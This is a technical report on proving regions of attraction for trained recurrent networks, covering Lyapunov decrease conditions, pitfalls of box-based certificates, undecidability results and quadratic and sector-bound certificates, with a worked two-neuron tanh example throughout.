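# Certified regions of attraction for trained recurrent networks

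## What a certified region of attraction is

A recurrent neural network holds a list of numbers, called its state, and at each step computes the next state from the current one and any new input. If the input is held fixed, the next state depends only on the current one, and the function F that takes one to the other is called the network's recurrent map. A trained network run with a fixed input often settles, meaning that after some number of steps its state hardly changes, and runs that start from somewhat different states end in the same place. The region of attraction of such a place is the set of all starting states that end there. A certified region of attraction is a set of states that has been proved to lie inside that region.

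The idea comes from control theory, where engineers want to know how far they can push a machine from its set point before it fails to return. The same mathematics applies to any learned model that feeds its state back into itself, and the reason to use it there is mostly safety. Agents can plan with world models, which are learned models that predict the results of actions, and proving anything about such an agent requires a model that allows proofs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for world models that are formally analyzable as well as predictive. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that accurate prediction is not enough because errors in the model's memory or dynamics can propagate into unsafe decisions. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and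 colleagues, 2026) points out that a neural model fitted to data from a stable system does not automatically inherit its stability. The usual stability check examines the model's behaviour very close to a resting state. It shows that the model returns to rest from some neighbourhood of that state, but not whether a particular disturbed state lies in that neighbourhood.

### Fixed points, attractors and a two-neuron example

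A fixed point is a state p with F(p) = p. Its region of attraction, also called its basin or domain of attraction, contains every state x for which the sequence x, F(x), F(F(x)) and so on converges to p. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021) gives this definition for recurrent networks with the input held fixed, and counts a fixed point as an attractor whenever its basin contains any other state. Because that includes points that repel nearly all their neighbours, this report uses a stricter definition. Every state that starts close enough to an attractor must converge to it, and states that start close to it must stay close on the way. An attractor can also be a cycle or some larger set. *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (2022) defines the region of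 attraction for invariant sets in general and notes that, without further assumptions, it can be disconnected or consist of a single point.

A small network makes all of this concrete, and it is small enough for its region of attraction to be known exactly:

F(x) = tanh(Wx), with W = [[1.2, −0.8], [−0.8, 1.2]].

Each of the two neurons excites itself with weight 1.2 and inhibits the other with weight 0.8, and the function tanh maps the results into the interval from −1 to 1. On the line x₂ = −x₁ the fixed-point equation reduces to a = tanh(2a), which has the positive solution a ≈ 0.9575, so p = (0.9575, −0.9575) and its mirror image −p are fixed points. The origin is also a fixed point. Near it the network behaves like the matrix W, which doubles the difference between the neurons' states (eigenvalue 2 in the direction (1, −1)) and shrinks their average (eigenvalue 0.4 in the direction (1,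 1)). The origin is therefore a saddle, a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. Under the looser definition above, it would count as an attractor, because a whole line of states converges to it.

The sign of x₁ − x₂ limits which states can converge to p. The inputs to the two tanh functions, the pre-activations, are 1.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ and −0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂, and they differ by 2(x₁ − x₂). Since tanh is increasing, F preserves the sign of x₁ − x₂. A state with x₁ < x₂ therefore never converges to p, and a state with x₁ = x₂ stays on that line and converges to the origin.

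For the converse, write d = x₁ − x₂ and s = x₁ + x₂, and suppose d > 0. By the addition formulas for tanh, the ratio s/d after one step is sinh(0.4s)/sinh(2d). After the first step |s| is below 2, so |s|/d shrinks by a factor of more than 4.5 at every later step. Eventually |s| < d, so x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative. Now let m be the smaller and M the larger of x₁ and −x₂. After the next step both numbers lie between tanh(2m) and tanh(2M). Iterating t → tanh(2t) from any positive start converges to 0.9575, so x₁ and −x₂ both converge to this value and the state converges to p.

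The region of attraction of p is therefore exactly the half-plane x₁ > x₂, and that of −p is the half-plane x₁ < x₂. If the sign of x₁ − x₂ represents the network's decision between two options, the region of p consists of the states from which the network settles on the first option. The line x₁ = x₂ is the separatrix, the boundary between the regions of attraction, and it consists of the states that converge to the saddle. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) traces such boundaries numerically in trained networks, including one trained on a two-choice decision task. Those networks have no conserved sign from which to read off the regions. In the two-neuron case, we know the exact regions and can check every certificate against them.

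### What a linearization leaves out

Researchers who study how a trained network computes usually begin with its fixed points. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) describes the standard method: minimize the squared distance between a state h and F(h), starting from many states that the network visits in use, and replace F by its linear approximation at each point found. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) still uses this method. It sampled 1,000 states from each of two memory periods in a task, searched from them for points where the network barely moves, and kept the 100 slowest. It then computed the largest eigenvalue magnitude at each of these "slow points", some of which are not fixed points.

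The linear approximation to F at p is given by the Jacobian J, the matrix of F's partial derivatives at p. If all eigenvalues of J have absolute value below 1, then p is an attractor. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) proves this, though its statement of the theorem misprints the bound as 0 instead of 1. If e is the deviation from p, then F(p + e) = p + Je + g(e), where g(e) is the error in the linear approximation. The eigenvalue condition guarantees that there is a quadratic measure of size in which J shrinks every deviation by at least a fixed fraction. As e goes to zero, g(e) becomes negligible relative to e, so it cannot undo the shrinking when e is small enough.

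How small is small enough depends on g, and J contains no information about g. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) note in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* that the continuous-time version of the theorem "does not quantify how far this stability extends". For example, the one-dimensional map F(x) = 0.5x + kx³ has the same linearization at zero, 0.5x, for every k > 0, but its region of attraction of zero is the interval |x| < √(0.5/k). This is |x| < 10 when k = 0.005 and |x| < 0.1 when k = 50.

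At the attractor p of the two-neuron network, the slope of tanh is 1 − 0.9575² ≈ 0.083, so J is 0.083 times W and has eigenvalues of about 0.166 and 0.033. A small deviation therefore loses more than four fifths of its length in a single step. The eigenvalues show that p attracts strongly nearby, but they can't be used to locate the line 1.35 units away beyond which the network makes the opposite decision. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) describes the same limitation in fixed-point analysis of trained networks, which locates the stable and unstable points but not the full boundary between them. The paper calls this a gap in the toolkit.

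### The Lyapunov theorem

The method for getting from "some neighbourhood" to a specific set goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of 1892. It uses a function V that assigns each state a number, something like its height above the attractor. One then checks an inequality about single steps instead of working out where trajectories end up.

Let S be a closed and bounded set of states that contains p, and suppose that F sends every state of S to a state of S. No trajectory that starts in S can then leave it; such a set is forward invariant. Let V be continuous on S, with V(p) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other state, and suppose that

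V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x in S other than p.

This inequality is the decrease condition. When it holds, V is a Lyapunov function on S, and every trajectory starting in S provably converges to p.

To prove convergence, we follow one trajectory in S. The values of V along it never rise and cannot drop below zero, so they approach some limit c. Because S is closed and bounded, the trajectory keeps returning, ever closer, to at least one state y in S, and continuity gives V(y) = c. The states one step after these returns come ever closer to F(y), so V(F(y)) = c as well. If y were any state other than p, the decrease condition would make V(F(y)) smaller than V(y), so y must be p. Since the trajectory cannot accumulate at any other state, it converges to p.

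References usually state this theorem for differential equations. *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2017) describes a "peculiar absence" of standard treatments for systems that move in steps, and Bof and colleagues wrote their report for much the same reason. The theorem is useful for networks because it lets us prove an inequality over a set, which computers can sometimes do, instead of running the network.

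The remaining requirement is a forward invariant set, which V also provides. A sublevel set of V consists of all states with V(x) ≤ c for some chosen number c. If the decrease condition holds throughout this set, then any state x in it has V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ c, so F(x) is in the set too. The inequality that drives trajectories towards p therefore also keeps them in the set. This is why nearly every certified region in the literature is a sublevel set of some function. The set has to be bounded and the decrease condition has to hold on all of it, but no condition is needed outside it. To prove that a particular set of starting states converges, it is then enough to fit that set inside such a sublevel set. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) bases its region-of-attraction certificate on this, and contrasts it with a Lyapunov function alone, which proves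 that some region exists but does not determine its size or shape.

Continuous-time models follow the same pattern. The state obeys a differential equation dx/dt = f(x), the eigenvalues of the Jacobian need negative real parts, and the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, meaning that V decreases at every instant. *Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (2026) states the resulting certificate for the connected piece of the sublevel set that contains the attractor, provided that this piece is closed and bounded. Continuous time is more convenient in one respect, because a trajectory must cross a set's boundary to leave it, while a recurrent map can jump over the boundary in a single step.

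### Why decrease on a box does not certify the box

Programs that prove inequalities about neural networks mostly work on boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. A sublevel set of a complicated V has no such simple description. Proving the decrease condition everywhere in a box around the attractor does not by itself make the box a certified region.

The two-neuron network shows that a proof of decrease over a whole box does not rule out a wrong decision from one of its corners. Let V(x) be the squared distance from p, and take the box with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −1.5 and 0.6. The decrease condition holds at every state of this box except p. (One can confirm this by hand with ten horizontal strips and a slope estimate near p, because the worst case in each strip is at a corner.) But the box crosses the separatrix at its upper left corner, (0.5, 0.6). One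 step takes that state to (0.119, 0.310), and V falls from 2.635 to 2.308. The new state is outside the box, where the decrease condition has not been checked. The next step takes it to (−0.104, 0.269), V rises to 2.631, and the network settles at −p.

The proof certifies a sublevel set of V inside the box. Here the sublevel sets are discs around p, and the largest one that fits has radius 0.4575. The section on quadratic functions gives better certificates for this network. A box can also be a certified region if F maps it into itself. If the upper bound on x₂ is lowered from 0.6 to −0.5, the box becomes a square, and after one step both x₁ and −x₂ lie between tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and 1, which is inside the square. Since the square is forward invariant and the decrease condition holds on it, every trajectory that starts there converges to p. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output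 Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example, a controlled system that multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step. With squared distance as V, the entire square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates can be certified, while the largest disc inside it misses the corners, which make up about a fifth of the area.

Their general recipe, which covers all these cases, is to choose a box B and a level ρ, and let S be the part of B where V is below ρ. The next step is to prove that, for each state x in S, V falls by at least a fixed fraction in the next step and F(x) is still in B. Since V(F(x)) is then also below ρ, F(x) lands in S, so S is forward invariant and the theorem applies. States of B with V at or above ρ need no check. The whole box may not be in the region of attraction, and requiring decrease throughout it is usually unnecessary. *Bridging Control with Neural Network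 Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verification programs, uses the same formulation and warns that this requirement is likely to fail even where a valid certificate exists.

The condition that F(x) stays in B is easy to forget. Earlier work, as Yang and colleagues describe it, proved decrease on the box, found the lowest value of V on the box's boundary, and certified everything inside with a smaller value. In continuous time that would be sound. A map, however, can carry a state clean over the wall to a place where V is low again and the decrease condition may fail. Even the textbook argument can slip here: Bof and colleagues, proving that a Lyapunov function implies stability, take it for granted that a step from inside a small ball ends inside the ball. (The theorem survives, since F is continuous and one can start from a smaller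 ball.)

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) closes the gap by using a second, larger box that contains every state reachable in one step from the first. Let c* be the minimum of V over the margin, the part of the larger box outside the inner one. A state in the inner box with V below c* moves to a state in the larger box with a still lower V. The new state cannot be in the margin, where V is at least c*, so it must be in the inner box. The paper's proposition claims slightly too much, because it covers all states with V below c*, and a neural V could also fall below c* far outside both boxes. The argument does hold for such states in the inner box.

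If F and V are continuous everywhere, keeping only the connected component of the sublevel set that contains p also fixes the problem, without a second box. The image of this component under F is connected, contains p because F(p) = p, and has V below the level throughout. It therefore lies in the same component, so states cannot leave that component, although they can jump out of others.

### Certificates and simulated estimates

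Most published pictures of regions of attraction are made by simulation and involve no proof. Researchers lay a grid over the state space, run the system from every node, and colour the node by where it ended up. Done with care, this can be very convincing. *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026), a study of a model of associative memory, integrated from every node of a 301 × 301 grid at a tolerance of 10⁻¹¹, then repeated 400 randomly chosen nodes at a looser tolerance and got the same label for each. But the nodes are 0.02 apart, and the simulations don't prove where the states between them end up.

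The gaps between grid points are small in two dimensions, but a full grid becomes impossible with more neurons. For an 81-neuron network, even two values per neuron would require about 2.4 × 10²⁴ runs. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) maps the basins of a network this size on selected two-dimensional slices.

Stopping a run after finitely many steps can also cause an error. Lambrechts and colleagues stop after a fixed number of steps and treat two runs as having reached the same attractor if their final states are within 10⁻⁴ of each other. With a cut-off of 20 steps, this rule fails on the two-neuron network when the runs start near the origin on opposite sides of the separatrix, with x₁ − x₂ equal to 10⁻¹² and −10⁻¹². The size of x₁ − x₂ at most doubles per step, so after 20 steps it is at most about a millionth. Both runs are still near the saddle,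 and the rule counts one attractor where there are two.

Training a neural Lyapunov function does not by itself prove that the decrease condition holds throughout a region, because training penalizes violations only at sampled states. Harting and colleagues note that such methods must either settle for probabilistic guarantees or add a separate verification step. *SCORE* (2026) deliberately uses a probabilistic certificate, based on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The corresponding formal certificate requires the true maximum of V's rate of change to be negative throughout the sublevel set, except in a small core that a local analysis has already covered. A statistical certificate may be the only feasible kind for a large network, but it does not establish the result for every state in the set, as a proof would.

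Simulation is still the least computationally demanding way to refute a claimed region. A two-step run from (0.5, 0.6) is enough to refute the box above, because x₁ starts out smaller than x₂, is still smaller after two steps, and will stay smaller.

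## Choosing the attractor, the input and the set of states

A certificate is a claim about one map, one attractor and one set of states. We have to choose all three before computing anything, and a bad choice won't show up in the computation, because a proof about the wrong object can still be valid.

### The input and the full state

A network that receives an input is a family of maps, one for each value of the input. In *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) define the echo index as the number of stable responses that coexist under a given input sequence. In one of their examples, changing the input while keeping the same weights changes the index from 1 to 2. They also prove that inputs of large enough amplitude force it to 1.

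The two-neuron network behaves in the same way. Adding a constant b to the first neuron's pre-activation and −b to the second's changes the fixed-point equation on the line x₂ = −x₁ to a = tanh(2a + b), which has three solutions when |b| is below about 0.533 and only one when |b| is larger. With b = 0.6, the fixed point near −p vanishes and every state converges to the one near p. This is because all the weights are positive in the coordinates x₁ and −x₂, so F preserves order. Any trajectory in the square from −1 to 1 therefore stays between the trajectories from (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which both converge to the remaining fixed point. With b = −0.6, the fixed point near p vanishes instead, so a certificate for p at zero input describes a resting state that no longer exists. A certificate must therefore specify the input value. A later section covers inputs that change during a run, which need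 a different kind of claim.

The state must contain every number, apart from the input, on which the next step depends. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors, a cell state c and a hidden state h. At each step it multiplies c by a "forget gate" between 0 and 1, adds a new contribution, and computes the new h from the new c. The gates and the new contribution depend on the old h. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the state as c and h together, for every layer. The next layer reads only h, but h alone is not enough, because two runs with the same h and different c can have different values of h at the next step. An output that the network feeds back to itself needs no extra entry in the state if the network computes it from the current state, as in the model of Ceni and colleagues.

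Plots of a trained network usually show two or three directions out of hundreds, and a certificate for such a projection does not cover the full state. In the two-neuron network, the states (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) have the same x₁ but converge to opposite attractors. The next value of x₁ depends on x₂, so we cannot define a map on x₁ alone and prove results about it.

*Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)* (Musau and Johnson, 2018) describes a network with two output neurons and three hidden ones that imitates a two-dimensional system with an attractor at the origin. Musau and Johnson simulated the network for 20 seconds from 100 points in the output plane, and its outputs stayed within 0.01 of the target system's. The results come only from simulation, because neither of the two reachability tools they tried could handle the model. It is easy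 to miss that all 100 starts lie on a two-dimensional sheet in the five-dimensional state space, because a formula set the hidden neurons' initial values from the outputs.

Let y be the outputs, h the hidden neurons and B the matrix in the formula. In the equations, h − By changes only through a leak with a time constant of a million, so it is practically constant over 20 seconds. If the network starts off the sheet, with outputs y but hidden neurons set to the formula's values for y − d, the outputs settle near d instead of the origin. A picture of the output plane does not show that this can happen.

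One can repair a projected certificate by proving the decrease condition for every value the omitted coordinates can take. Even then, a function V that ignores some coordinates is zero on a whole set of states, so it proves convergence to that set rather than to a point.

### A bounded set to work in

The Lyapunov theorem requires a closed and bounded set. For a plain tanh network, the closed cube [−1, 1]ⁿ meets this requirement. One step takes any state into the open cube (−1, 1)ⁿ, so all attractors lie there and the closed cube is forward invariant. Restricting the analysis to the closed cube loses nothing, because a state outside it belongs to a region of attraction exactly when its successor does. The weights often give a tighter bound. In the two-neuron network, the absolute values of the weights into each neuron sum to 2, so from the second step on no coordinate exceeds tanh(2) ≈ 0.964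 in absolute value.

Ceni and colleagues allow "leaky" neurons, which keep a fraction 1 − α of their previous value at each step. The closed cube is still forward invariant, but a state outside it may take many steps to enter. At each step, the amount by which a coordinate exceeds 1 falls to at most 1 − α times its previous value.

In an LSTM, h lies between −1 and 1 after one step, but c has no built-in limit. If no forget gate exceeds f and no new contribution to c exceeds g in size, then |c| at the next step is at most f|c| + g, so the set where |c| ≤ g/(1 − f) is forward invariant. With g = 0.8, this limit is 8 for f = 0.9 and 80 for f = 0.99, which leaves a very large box to search. Yoshihara and colleagues tighten the limit iteratively. The limit on c keeps |h| strictly below 1, the smaller range of h lowers the largest possible gate values, and these give a smaller limit on c. Each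 round yields a smaller forward invariant set that is valid for all inputs in a stated box, and therefore for any fixed input in that box.

ReLU networks have no such guarantee, because max(0, z) has no upper limit and trajectories can grow without bound. The certificate itself must therefore include the bounded set.

### Fixed points known only to numerical precision

An optimizer returns a point q where F(q) is close to q but almost never equal to it. If we centre V on q, the decrease condition fails at q, since V(q) = 0 and V(F(q)) > 0, and by continuity it also fails at nearby states. For the two-neuron network, we have written p as (0.9575, −0.9575), but F moves that rounded point by about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

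The remedy is to enclose q in a small closed ball K. Let S be a closed, bounded and forward invariant set that contains K. It is then enough to prove that F maps K into itself and that V falls at every state of S outside the interior of K. Those states form a closed and bounded set, so V falls by at least some fixed amount per step there. This can't go on forever, so every trajectory from S enters K and stays there.

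We have then proved that the state converges to the ball. That is enough for many purposes if the radius is 10⁻⁵ and nothing downstream depends on the sixth decimal. It doesn't prove that the state converges to a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point in K, because a continuous map of a ball into itself always has one, but trajectories could circle around it indefinitely.

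To claim convergence to a point, we need a separate argument inside K, and the contraction mapping theorem usually provides it. Suppose that F shrinks the distance between any two states of K at least by a factor L < 1, and moves the centre q by at most (1 − L)r, where r is the radius. Then F maps K into itself, K contains exactly one fixed point, and every state in K converges to it. For the two-neuron network, take r = 10⁻⁵. The slope of tanh stays below 0.084 at the relevant pre-activations and W stretches lengths by at most 2, so L = 0.17 will do. The centre may then move by up to 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, and it moves by 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The true p therefore exists, within 10⁻⁵ of the rounded one. (A strict proof also bounds the rounding error in these numbers, by computing with intervals.)

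The same test is worth running on the "slow points" that a fixed-point search returns. If a slow point fails the test, there may be no fixed point nearby to certify. A separate problem is that verification programs have trouble close to a fixed point even when we know its exact location.

### Moving the fixed point to the origin

Most theorems assume that the attractor is the origin. For a network F(x) = tanh(Wx + b) with a fixed point p, let e = x − p be the deviation and v = Wp + b the pre-activations at p. Since p = tanh(v), the deviation at the next step is

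tanh(v + We) − tanh(v).

The weights are the same and the bias has gone, but neuron i now has its own activation function, φᵢ(z) = tanh(vᵢ + z) − tanh(vᵢ). Like tanh, this function is zero at zero, as required, and increases with a slope of at most 1, but otherwise it looks quite different. In the two-neuron network v₁ ≈ 1.915, so φ₁ has slope 0.083 at zero and takes values between −1.9575 and 0.0425. Its steepest slope is 1, at z = −1.915. If a deviation pushes the first neuron's pre-activation back towards zero, the slope can therefore be up to twelve times the one used in the linearization.

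*Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) assumes an activation with slope exactly 1 at zero and values between −1 and 1. Plain tanh satisfies both conditions, but φ₁ satisfies neither. The paper's test for global stability also applies to φ₁, because its proof requires only that the activation lie between the horizontal axis and the line of slope 1. However, the test is of no use here, since a network with two attractors has no globally stable fixed point. The regional tests would need new proofs for φ₁, because they compare the activation with a function clipped at ±1 and φ₁ falls well below −1.

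### Cycles, line attractors and chaos

A point on a cycle of period m is a fixed point of the m-fold map, which applies F m times, so we can certify the cycle by applying the fixed-point theory to that map. If we reverse the sign of every weight in the two-neuron network, p and −p become a cycle of period 2. Because tanh is odd, the sign changes cancel over two steps, and the twofold map is the same as before. The cycle's region of attraction is therefore the union of the two half-planes, which is the whole plane except the line x₁ = x₂.

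Using the m-fold map has two drawbacks. It is a network m times as deep, so computed bounds on it are looser. Also, a set S that is forward invariant under the m-fold map may not be forward invariant under F, since a trajectory may leave S before returning at the mth step. The union of S, F(S) and so on up to the (m − 1)th image is forward invariant under F, and this is the set to check if some states are dangerous to pass through.

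A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points, which a network can use to store a number. One example is a pair of ReLU neurons, each with weight 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. After the first step both states are non-negative. Their sum then stays constant (eigenvalue 1), while their difference shrinks to a fifth at every step (eigenvalue 0.2). Every state (a, a) with a ≥ 0 is fixed, and a is the stored number. No single point on the line attracts all nearby states, so V must measure the distance to the line. V = |x₁ − x₂| works here, and it proves that the state converges to the line, but not to which point.

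Trained networks rarely have an eigenvalue of exactly 1. If the self-weight is 0.599 instead of 0.6, the sum halves about every 693 steps and the only attractor is the origin. One then has to choose whether to certify that the state stays near the line for a stated number of steps or that it eventually converges to the origin. When an eigenvalue is exactly 1, the linearization does not determine even local stability. For example, the maps x − x³ and x + x³ both have slope 1 at zero, but zero attracts nearby points under the first and repels them under the second.

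Chaotic attractors are harder to describe. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* establishes chaos in trained networks by finding homoclinic points, where the set of states that converge to a saddle crosses the set of states that emanate from it. These crossings create a fractal geometry, so we can't expect a usable formula for the distance to the attractor. The usual goal is instead a trapping set, a closed and bounded set T that F maps into the interior of T. Trajectories that enter T never leave, and T contains an attracting set, whatever shape that set has. To prove that trajectories from a larger set enter T, we show that V decreases outside T, as with the ball K. A tanh network's cube is already a trapping set, so a useful one has to be smaller, for instance small enough to exclude every state that produces an unsafe output.

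### What no general procedure can decide

Even for one of the simplest kinds of recurrent network, no program can always compute the exact region of attraction from the weights. These networks multiply the state by a matrix A of rational numbers and clip each coordinate to the interval from −1 to 1. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001) proved that no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every A, whether all trajectories converge to the origin. An algorithm for exact regions of attraction would determine this, provided one could check whether the region it returned was the whole space.

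The proof uses networks to simulate Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computers. Hooper proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide whether a given Turing machine halts from every configuration. Blondel and colleagues encode the machine's configuration in the network's state and add a component that stays at 1 while the simulation runs properly. Once that component drops below 1, the whole state goes to zero. The network therefore has a trajectory that does not converge to the origin if and only if the machine runs forever from some configuration.

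The problem stays undecidable even if all eigenvalues of A are zero. The linearization then sends every small deviation to exactly zero within n steps, but no algorithm can decide in general whether distant states also converge to zero. Local stability, however, can be decided from the eigenvalues. So can global stability when A is symmetric, because if all eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, A shortens every nonzero vector and clipping can't lengthen it.

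Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, extends the result to linear systems with ReLU controllers, since two ReLUs can reproduce the clipping function. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) extends it to model predictive control, where a controller solves an optimization problem at every step. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, prove that even local asymptotic stability is undecidable for differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides. None of these theorems is specifically about tanh networks, though it would be surprising if stability were easier to decide for them in general.

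The 2001 theorem rules out a single procedure that always stops with the right answer for every matrix of every size. The paper leaves open whether the problem is also undecidable in some fixed dimension. We can still prove convergence for a particular network, as we did for the two-neuron one. We can also use methods that are sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever they certify is true but they may fail to certify something true. Blondel and colleagues give one such method. It checks that the eigenvalues of A are below 1 in magnitude, then computes successive images of the cube until one lies strictly inside the cube. From that step on, clipping never occurs, so the network is linear and every state converges. This search eventually succeeds on every globally stable network of this kind, but it runs forever on the others, and there is no computable time limit after which we can safely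 give up.

Looking for counterexamples in parallel doesn't settle every case, because the same paper proves that some of these networks are not globally stable and yet have no cycle, and no fixed point other than the origin, for a search to find. Korda's method looks for a polynomial Lyapunov function of a chosen degree. He points out that, because of the undecidability result, no formula in the weights can give a sufficient degree in advance. Finding a function proves that the system is stable, but a failed search may mean either that the system is unstable or that the degree is too low.

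## Quadratic certificates from the linearization

The linearization at an attractor proves that all states in some neighbourhood of it converge to it. To certify a region of known size, we also need a Lyapunov function and a bound on how far the network departs from its linearization. The simplest Lyapunov functions are quadratic, V(x) = eᵀPe, where e = x − p is the deviation from the attractor p. The matrix P must be positive definite, meaning symmetric with eᵀPe > 0 for every nonzero e. The sublevel sets of V are then ellipsoids centred on p, and P determines their shape.

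### The Lyapunov equation

If the network were exactly linear, e would become Je after one step, and V would change by eᵀ(JᵀPJ − P)e. We therefore pick a positive definite matrix Q, usually the identity I, and solve

JᵀPJ − P = −Q

for P. This is the discrete Lyapunov equation. Its solution makes V fall by eᵀQe at every step of the linear system. For n neurons it amounts to n(n + 1)/2 linear equations in the entries of P. A positive definite solution exists exactly when all eigenvalues of J are below 1 in absolute value, and it equals the sum Q + JᵀQJ + (J²)ᵀQJ² + …. With Q = I, V(x) is the total of the squared deviations along the whole linear trajectory from e, and each step removes the first term, |e|².

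Squared distance doesn't always work as a Lyapunov function, even when the linearization is stable. For example, J = [[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]] has both eigenvalues at 0.5, but it sends the deviation (0, 1) to (5, 0.5), so the squared distance rises from 1 to 25.25 before it shrinks. The Lyapunov equation with Q = I gives P ≈ [[1.33, 4.44], [4.44, 75.41]], and V falls from 75.41 to 74.41 on the same step.

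For the two-neuron network, by contrast, the ellipses are nearly circular. The network's Jacobian at p is symmetric with eigenvalues of about 0.166 and 0.033, so P has the same eigenvectors and its eigenvalues are 1/(1 − 0.166²) ≈ 1.028 and 1/(1 − 0.033²) ≈ 1.001. The axes of each ellipse therefore differ in length by about 1.4%.

### From the remainder to a guaranteed size

For the real network, e becomes Je + g(e), where g(e) is the error in the linear approximation. Substituting this into V and using the Lyapunov equation gives

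V(F(x)) − V(x) = −eᵀQe + 2eᵀJᵀPg + gᵀPg.

The first term is negative, and the other two could cancel it if g is large. Suppose we know that |g(e)| ≤ γ|e| whenever |e| ≤ r. Write ‖M‖ for the largest factor by which a matrix M stretches a vector, and q for the smallest eigenvalue of Q. The change in V is then at most

−(q − 2γ‖PJ‖ − γ²‖P‖)|e|²,

which is negative if γ is small enough. For a smooth network |g(e)| ≤ c|e|² for some constant c, at least near p. We can then take γ = cr and make it small by choosing a small r.

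The decrease condition now holds on a ball of radius r, but a ball is not usually a sublevel set of V. The largest sublevel set inside the ball is the ellipsoid eᵀPe ≤ mr², where m is the smallest eigenvalue of P. This ellipsoid is forward invariant and is the certified region.

For the two-neuron network, c comes from the curvature of tanh, whose second derivative never exceeds 0.770 in size, so the linear approximation to one neuron is off by at most 0.385 times the square of the change in its pre-activation. The worst direction for e is (1, −1), which changes both pre-activations by √2|e|, and combining the two errors gives |g(e)| ≤ 1.089|e|². With the P above, the change in V is negative when γ < 0.834, so r can be anything below 0.834/1.089 ≈ 0.766. The certified ellipse reaches 0.755 towards the separatrix and 0.766 along it. This clearly improves on the disc of radius 0.4575 from the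 earlier box, but 0.755 is still not much more than half the distance to the separatrix.

### Slopes and chords in the two-neuron network

Most of the loss comes from using the largest curvature of tanh everywhere. We can do better by bounding tanh only where the network uses it. Since P is close to the identity, we may as well set P = I and look for discs.

One way to certify a region is to bound the slopes of the activations. W stretches no vector by more than a factor of 2, so if both slopes are below 1/2 throughout a disc, F brings any two states in the disc closer together. The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z), which is below 1/2 when |z| > 0.8814. The first neuron's pre-activation at p is 1.9150, so it can fall by 1.0336 before the slope reaches 1/2. A deviation of length r changes it by at most 1.4422r, because the row (1.2, −0.8) of W has length √2.08 ≈ 1.4422. The second neuron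 gives the same limit by symmetry. The limiting radius is therefore 1.0336/1.4422 ≈ 0.7167, and every disc around p with a smaller radius is a certified region.

This is even less than the curvature bound gave, because the slope condition proves a stronger property than we need, that every pair of trajectories in the disc converges, not only that each one converges to p. This property is useful when, for example, a controller has to keep an estimated state close to the real one. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties and application to MPC design* (2025) uses a regional condition of this type, which bounds the activation's slope between any two pre-activations in an interval.

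A Lyapunov function only compares a state with the attractor, so it is enough to bound the slope of the chord between their points on the tanh curve. For the first neuron, the chord runs from (1.915, 0.9575) at the attractor to (u, tanh(u)) at the current pre-activation u. At u = 0 its slope is 0.9575/1.915, which is exactly 1/2 because 0.9575 solves a = tanh(2a). For positive u the curve bends downwards, so the chord is flatter. While both pre-activations keep their signs, both chord slopes stay below 1/2 and the state gets closer to p at every step. The first pre-activation can now fall by the full 1.9150 before reaching zero, so the radius becomes 1.9150/1.4422, or about 1.328.

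No certified disc around p can have a radius above the distance from p to the separatrix, which is (0.9575 + 0.9575)/√2 = 1.3541. The chord bound gets within 2% of this limit. The squared distance from p, V, decreases throughout the open disc of radius 1.3541. The chord bound proves this everywhere except in two slivers near the origin, where one pre-activation has changed sign. In the slivers, d = x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.16, and a direct estimate shows that V changes by at most −1.69d + 1.5d² − 0.42s², where s = x₁ + x₂. This is negative, so the 0.026 gap in radius comes from the bound on tanh and not from the choice of V.

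### Sector bounds and the S-procedure

In a larger network we can't find the right bound by hand, but the chord argument turns into something a computer can search for. Let z be the change in a neuron's pre-activation and φ(z) the resulting change in its activation. The function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph stays between the lines αz and βz, which we can write as one inequality:

(φ(z) − αz)(βz − φ(z)) ≥ 0.

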